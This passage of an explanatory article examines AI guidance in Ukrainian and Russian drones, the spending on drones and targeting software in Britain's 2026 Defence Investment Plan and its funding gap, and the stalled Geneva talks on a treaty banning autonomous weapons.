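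These flights were for spying. In August Sabbagh's byline appeared on an analysis of a more dangerous drone, which was carrying up to 800 grams of explosive when it was found inside the secure area of Leipzig airport, close to Ukrainian cargo planes. A faulty detonator had stopped it from exploding. Investigators had not identified who sent it, though early evidence pointed towards Russia.

### How much of this is AI?

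The directory lists no article by Sabbagh on how AI steers drones in Ukraine. The evidence on that question comes from American think tanks and The New York Times, and it is context for his reporting on Fire Point, the August raid and the flights over Europe.

Both armies want software on board their drones mainly because of jamming. A drone normally depends on two radio links, one from navigation satellites for its position and one that carries video to the pilot and commands back. The satellite signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter on the same frequency can drown it out or give the drone a false position. Jamming the other link cuts off the pilot's video.

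Fire Point deals with the first problem mostly without AI. Its early drones used navigation equipment from a Western company, but Russia learned to disrupt it, and Fire Point began writing its own software, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine produces one Flamingo long-range missile per day* (2025). The company also makes an antenna with several receiving elements. By combining their signals, the antenna can filter out signals from the jammer's direction and still receive those from the satellites. If the satellite signal disappears anyway, the Flamingo can fall back on inertial guidance, which calculates the missile's position by measuring its accelerations and turns. Small errors add up over a long flight, so the missile may reach the right district but miss the target building.

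The Flamingo flies for hours without anyone steering it, but it isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target factory and entered its position before launch. *With Human Eyes, Ukraine's Flamingo Drone Missile Is Probably A Lot More Accurate* (Axe, 2026) discusses putting a human operator back in control to improve its aim, though this might reduce its range.

AI matters more for FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap and steered by a pilot watching the camera feed. The pilot often loses the picture just before impact, as the drone drops behind trees or comes close to a jammer on the target vehicle. Terminal guidance is meant to cover those last few hundred metres. The pilot finds a lorry, for example, and marks it on the screen. Software stores what the lorry looks like, searches for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre,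 so the drone can carry on after the link fails. The pilot has still chosen the target, but because the software follows a pattern of pixels, it may switch to a similar-looking car that passes in front of the lorry.

For target recognition, developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can draw a box around an object in a new picture and estimate the likelihood that it is, say, a tank. The same software can advise a pilot, or it can be used in an autonomous weapon, where the drone attacks anything that scores above a set likelihood. The change may take only a few lines of code, so it is difficult to tell from a wreck which kind of drone it was.

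In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) found that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in use on the battlefield in Ukraine, but that software guiding the drone could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. By those figures an army would need five to ten drones for each hit without the software and one or two with it. That gives armies a strong reason to buy it long before anyone trusts a machine to choose targets. The Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the fighting daily, reached a similar conclusion about autonomy in June 2025.

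According to The New York Times, an AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, in July 2026, more than a year after both findings. "AI-guided" could mean that an operator marked the target and software finished the attack, which CSIS had already described in 2025. It could also mean that the drone found and chose its victims alone, in which case the think tanks' conclusion would no longer hold for at least one Russian weapon. The drone's code or its operator's orders could show which happened, but the deaths alone can't, because an operator can mark civilians and software can mistake them for soldiers.

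## British and Nato plans for military AI, and the debate over a treaty

In November 2020 The Guardian ran a story headlined "Robot soldiers could make up quarter of British army by 2030s", which the journalist directory lists among Sabbagh's work. It drew on a Sky News interview with General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces. Carter suspected the army might one day be 120,000 strong, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows".

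Carter was guessing, and he stressed that he was not setting a target. He also had a reason to talk up the technology, since robotic warfare stood to gain money from a five-year defence review that the government had postponed. According to Engadget's *UK general says a quarter of the army could be robots*, he used the interview to press the government to go ahead with the review. New weapons take years to develop, so they need a budget that lasts more than a year.

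Other outlets kept Carter's caveat but put it well below the headline. Robitzki's *Top General Says “Robot Soldiers” Could Make Up 25 Percent*, published on the technology site Futurism, said the army might "enlist tens of thousands of robotic soldiers" and had a heading that played on the Terminator films. Forces News' *Britain’s Future Robotic Army* made the same joke and dated the remark to 2019, a year too early.

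Both Engadget and Robitzki linked the robots to the army's trouble in finding recruits. The army had 73,870 trained soldiers at the time and wanted 82,050. But by Carter's numbers, the robots would not replace people, because an army of 120,000 with 30,000 robots would still have 90,000 humans, about 16,000 more than it had then.

The word "robot" was also vague. The Guardian story included the i9, a small drone with two shotguns that a soldier pilots into a building. If machines like that count as robots, Carter's guess could come true without the army owning any autonomous weapons. The figure of 30,000 would also not be large, since Fire Point in Ukraine could build that many drones in 150 days at 200 a day.

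### What the army has acquired since

The army's progress with ground robots has been slow. In 2021 Forces News listed bomb-disposal robots already in use and a supply vehicle, Titan, that had passed its first trials in 2018. Royal Marines had just tested swarms of drones in mock raids on radar and missile sites. Ward reports in *UK military to deploy AI-driven drones and robots in battlefield role* that four years later a defence minister, Luke Pollard, declined to tell an MP the budget for uncrewed ground vehicles because the programmes were still in their "Concept Phase".

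The Ministry of Defence's June 2026 spending plan, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), sets aside £150 million "to commence" developing and producing these vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain is building a robot army. The army has more experience with aircraft. It has flown Watchkeeper surveillance drones for so long that the plan calls them "legacy" equipment and funds a replacement. Rapstone, the army's programme for getting new weapons to troops quickly, receives another £50 million over twelve months.

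### The Strategic Defence Review

Carter's general idea became government policy in the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, a ten-year blueprint for the armed forces. The review, as quoted by Ward, recommended a "shift towards greater use of autonomy and Artificial Intelligence" in Britain's conventional forces. It proposed a "high-low" mix, in which large numbers of drones in the air, on land, and on and under the sea would work alongside crewed jets and ships. For example, a commander might send a cheap drone to look for an air defence battery and keep an expensive jet out of range until the drone has found it.

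All of this needs a shared network, which the review called a "common digital foundation", so that a navy drone can send what it detects to an army gun crew. The review also recommended a Digital Targeting Web, to connect systems that find targets with weapons that can hit them, and an Uncrewed Systems Centre, to set common standards. One reason it gave for using AI is that a drone with the right software can keep watch while its operators sleep.

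According to the Ministry of Defence's later summary, the review held that whoever gets new technology to the troops fastest will win. The war in Ukraine gives that view some support, since both sides constantly change their drones and jammers. But the review deferred decisions on budgets, and the armed forces waited another year for them.

### What £5bn for drones buys

Sabbagh correctly reported that the Defence Investment Plan contained £5 billion for drones. The plan promises "over £5bn" for autonomous systems in the four financial years to 2029/30. In *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to Parliament as defence secretary, Jarvis called this Britain's largest ever investment in drone warfare. The items with a price add up to about £4.8 billion, and others, such as a taskforce to get drones to the troops quickly, have no price.

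| What the money buys | Amount |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed ships and submarines for the navy | at least £1.3bn |
| Minehunting drones, bought jointly with France | £1.1bn |
| Cheap, expendable drones and weapons for the army, marines and special forces | £400m |
| Long-range army surveillance drones (Project Corvus) | £310m |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310m |
| Uncrewed jets to fly with RAF fighters | £300m |
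| Drones for the navy's aircraft carriers | almost £250m |
| Systems to protect cables and pipelines on the seabed | £230m |
| Armed drones to fly with the army's Apache helicopters (Project Nyx) | £220m |
| Long-range one-way attack drones and munitions | at least £210m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m |
| Small drones and other payloads launched from aircraft | £50m |

About 60% of the priced money in the headline figure goes on naval systems, rather than small drones like those used on the Ukrainian front. More than a third of that naval spending is for finding mines. The two lines for cheap, expendable weapons come to £610 million, about an eighth of the priced total. If the £210 million for one-way attack weapons were all spent on drones at the price of Fire Point's FP-1, it would buy roughly 5,000, less than a month of that company's claimed output.

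Project Nyx should give the army up to 24 armed drones by 2030, for about £9 million each including development. The plan calls both these drones and minehunters "autonomous", so the label alone doesn't mean that a drone will choose whom to attack.

The UK government promised in *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* (2026) that Storm Shroud, an electronic warfare drone, would enter service during 2026. The uncrewed jets are further off, with a demonstrator due to fly by 2030.

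### Software for finding targets

The plan gives the Digital Targeting Web £1.8 billion over the same four years. Its planners talk of connecting "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". For example, a drone might film a missile launcher in a wood. The network would carry the picture to a headquarters, where software might identify the launcher and work out that a gun battery, a ship and a jet could all reach it. An officer would then pick one and give the order. The web is a command-and-control system with built-in decision-support software, much like Israel's Tzayad.

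Jarvis promised that it would cut the time from decision to strike "faster than ever before". Getting the drone's picture to headquarters sooner does not make a strike less safe, but giving the officer less time to decide may, because that is when someone can notice that the supposed launcher is a farm vehicle. The pressure on Israeli analysts, described above, is a good reason to ask which of the two steps the army intends to shorten. The army's own version, Project Asgard, shares a £1.6 billion allocation with its drones.

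The plan's chapter on AI names only £300 million of programmes:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, which must deliver AI tools to the forces in bursts of six to nine months. Its tasks include swarms of drones, faster planning and sorting intelligence.
- £100 million for Project Frontier, which builds decision-support software and prepares for more powerful AI.
- £80 million for software to help army commanders decide.
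- £20 million for sifting data from underwater surveillance.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK gives a much larger figure for military AI, over £5 billion. It may be counting wider programmes that contain AI, and the ministry itself says it spends much more on AI than these specific programmes cost. No clear line separates an AI programme from a radio network that runs some AI, so neither figure is a good measure of how much Britain is spending on machines that help choose targets.

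### The £4.7bn gap

Sabbagh also reported a £4.7 billion funding gap, which the government confirmed on the day it published the plan. Ministers had promised the Ministry of Defence an extra £15 billion over four years but had decided on funding sources for only £10.3 billion of it, according to UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded*.

Most of the £10.3 billion came from other departments' investment budgets. A 1% cut across Whitehall raised £4 billion, the energy department gave up another £2 billion, and the transport department up to £700 million from roads. The Treasury provided a further £3.4 billion mainly by taking over costs that the ministry would otherwise have had to meet, such as security guarantees for Ukraine after a ceasefire, rather than by giving it new cash. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, left the last £4.7 billion to the autumn Budget.

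Keir Starmer had promised the money but was leaving office, so the next prime minister would have to find it. AJ Bell's *UK Defence secretary faces questions on funding gap left to Burnham* reported questions about whether Starmer's likely successor, Andy Burnham, had known about the funding gap he was inheriting. *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, called the missing money "one key early decision for the next Prime Minister".

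The £4.7 billion was money the government had promised without saying how it would pay, whereas the £28 billion that defence chiefs had wanted was the estimated gap between the forces' plans and their budget. The plan never offered to cover all of that gap. In January 2026 the chief of the defence staff had admitted to MPs that the forces were "forecasting to spend more than the budget we have", as a peer recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence budget shortfall* (2026). Asked about the £28 billion after the plan came out, Pollard told MPs that he did not recognise the precise figures and blamed unfunded projects left by the previous government, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He had a point about the inheritance, because the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had earlier found a £16.9 billion shortfall in the equipment plans, as Dods Political Intelligence's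 *The Defence Investment Plan* notes.

John Healey had resigned as defence secretary over an earlier version of the settlement. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) quotes his letter of 12 June, in which he complained that the offer "falls well short of what is required" and that too much of the money came late. He wanted defence spending to reach 3% of GDP in 2030, but the offer reached 2.68%. Janes judged that the final plan dealt with the timing, since the budget grows fastest in 2027, but hardly changed the total. Its analysts also thought the government's figure of 2.7% relied on counting intelligence and other non-military spending. They expected about 2.3% in 2029 on a narrower count.

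Jarvis replied that the plan included £1.5 billion more than when he took over from Healey, that he had moved another £1 billion within it towards modern warfare, and that the government had kept to its borrowing rules. Drone Wars UK criticised the increases as "eye-watering" and dismissed complaints that they were too small.

Four months later Healey, whom Burnham had made chancellor, had to close the gap. In the Budget of 28 October 2026 he said that "reprioritization" in other departments would cover the £4.7 billion, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). The chair of the Commons Defence Committee, Tan Dhesi, accepted in the Defence Committee's *Budget* (2026) that the plan was now fully funded. Sabbagh's figure was right when he reported it but is now out of date.

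The settlement is fully funded only if the Ministry of Defence finds about £11 billion in efficiency savings by 2030, as Matthew Powell pointed out in The Conversation. That is more than twice the gap that caused the row. If the savings don't appear, ministers will have to cut or delay something, and it is easier to delay a drone programme that has barely started than a submarine that is already half-built.

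### Nato's 3.5% target

Sabbagh covered the 2026 Nato summit in Ankara. Britain and its Nato allies have promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence by 2035, a target that matters to the drone plans mainly after 2030. The British plan leaves part of the money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated because the ministry expects to buy technology that nobody has invented yet. Under the plan, at least £17 billion should go to the Digital Targeting Web and its underlying networks, which would also give Nato allies a better picture of the battlefield.

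This is sensible if the money arrives. A ministry that had fixed its drone purchases for the next decade in 2020 would have bought many of the wrong ones. But the IFS estimates that reaching 3.5% would take about an extra £25 billion a year by 2035, roughly five times what the plan gives drones over four years. *Chart of the week defence investment plan*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, put the cost of reaching just 3% by 2030 at around £11 billion a year. Dhesi complained that the October Budget had put off the decisions again, to the 2027 spending review, and for now the later and more ambitious half of Britain's drone programme is only an intention.

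### How much human control does Britain promise?

Other people's accounts of Sabbagh's work don't mention any reporting on the negotiations over autonomous weapons, though much of what he covers depends on the outcome.

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase is deliberately looser than requiring a human in the loop. A warship under attack from a dozen missiles has seconds to respond, and its crew may have to let the defences fire by themselves. In that case, the human involvement is deciding when to switch the defences on and what they may shoot at.

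Most people would accept that for missiles over open sea, but the policy's wording could also cover the soldier in the first section, who sent a weapon to hunt for military lorries on a road. Whether his involvement was appropriate to the context depends on who else uses the road, and the policy leaves that judgement to the armed forces. Drone Wars UK titled its assessment of the policy "Fine words, Few assurances".

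The 2026 plan promises clear frameworks for "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI", and gives the Uncrewed Systems Centre a leading role in regulation. The centre will know the technology well, but it's a poor choice of body to refuse approval for drones because it also coordinates getting them into service.

### Why a treaty is so difficult

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, want a binding treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict or control. It would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate. These rules would allow the warship's missile defences but ban a drone that searched a city for men with rifles.

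The case for a ban on targeting people is strongest where a person's behaviour determines whether attacking them is legal. A soldier becomes an illegal target the moment he puts up his hands to surrender, yet he looks much like one who isn't surrendering. The proposals treat objects more leniently because a lorry carrying a rocket launcher doesn't change status that way.

Russia, the United States, India and Israel have resisted a binding treaty, and British diplomats have argued that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require every attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty answer that those laws are based on a person making the judgement, and don't specify how much of it that person may hand over to software.

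Governments also have military reasons for resisting a treaty, which they press less openly. An army that gives up autonomy may lose drones to jamming in places where its enemy's autonomous drones keep flying. Cheating would also be hard to detect, since outsiders still can't say whether the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia targeted them autonomously.

The difficulty of checking compliance is serious and would defeat a treaty that depended on inspectors counting weapons. Rules on how weapons are used could still influence what companies sell, what armies train for and what commanders have to justify afterwards. Those effects would be weakest in the states that most worry their neighbours.

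### The November 2026 conference

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious time to begin formal negotiations.

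Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day of the conference. Two days later, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC appealed to governments to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Halfway through the conference, campaigners had counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

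The convention has 128 members. If all 98 belong to it, about three-quarters of the membership wanted a treaty. That would be enough to win almost any vote, but not to reach a decision by consensus. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the delegates could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban and ended the week with only a minimal consensus.

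Supporters of a treaty could now leave the Geneva talks and write one among themselves, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither agreement. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything agreed in Geneva, but it would probably not bind Russia, which is already using AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Britain joined both earlier treaties, and would have to decide whether to make its promise of "context-appropriate" human involvement legally binding.
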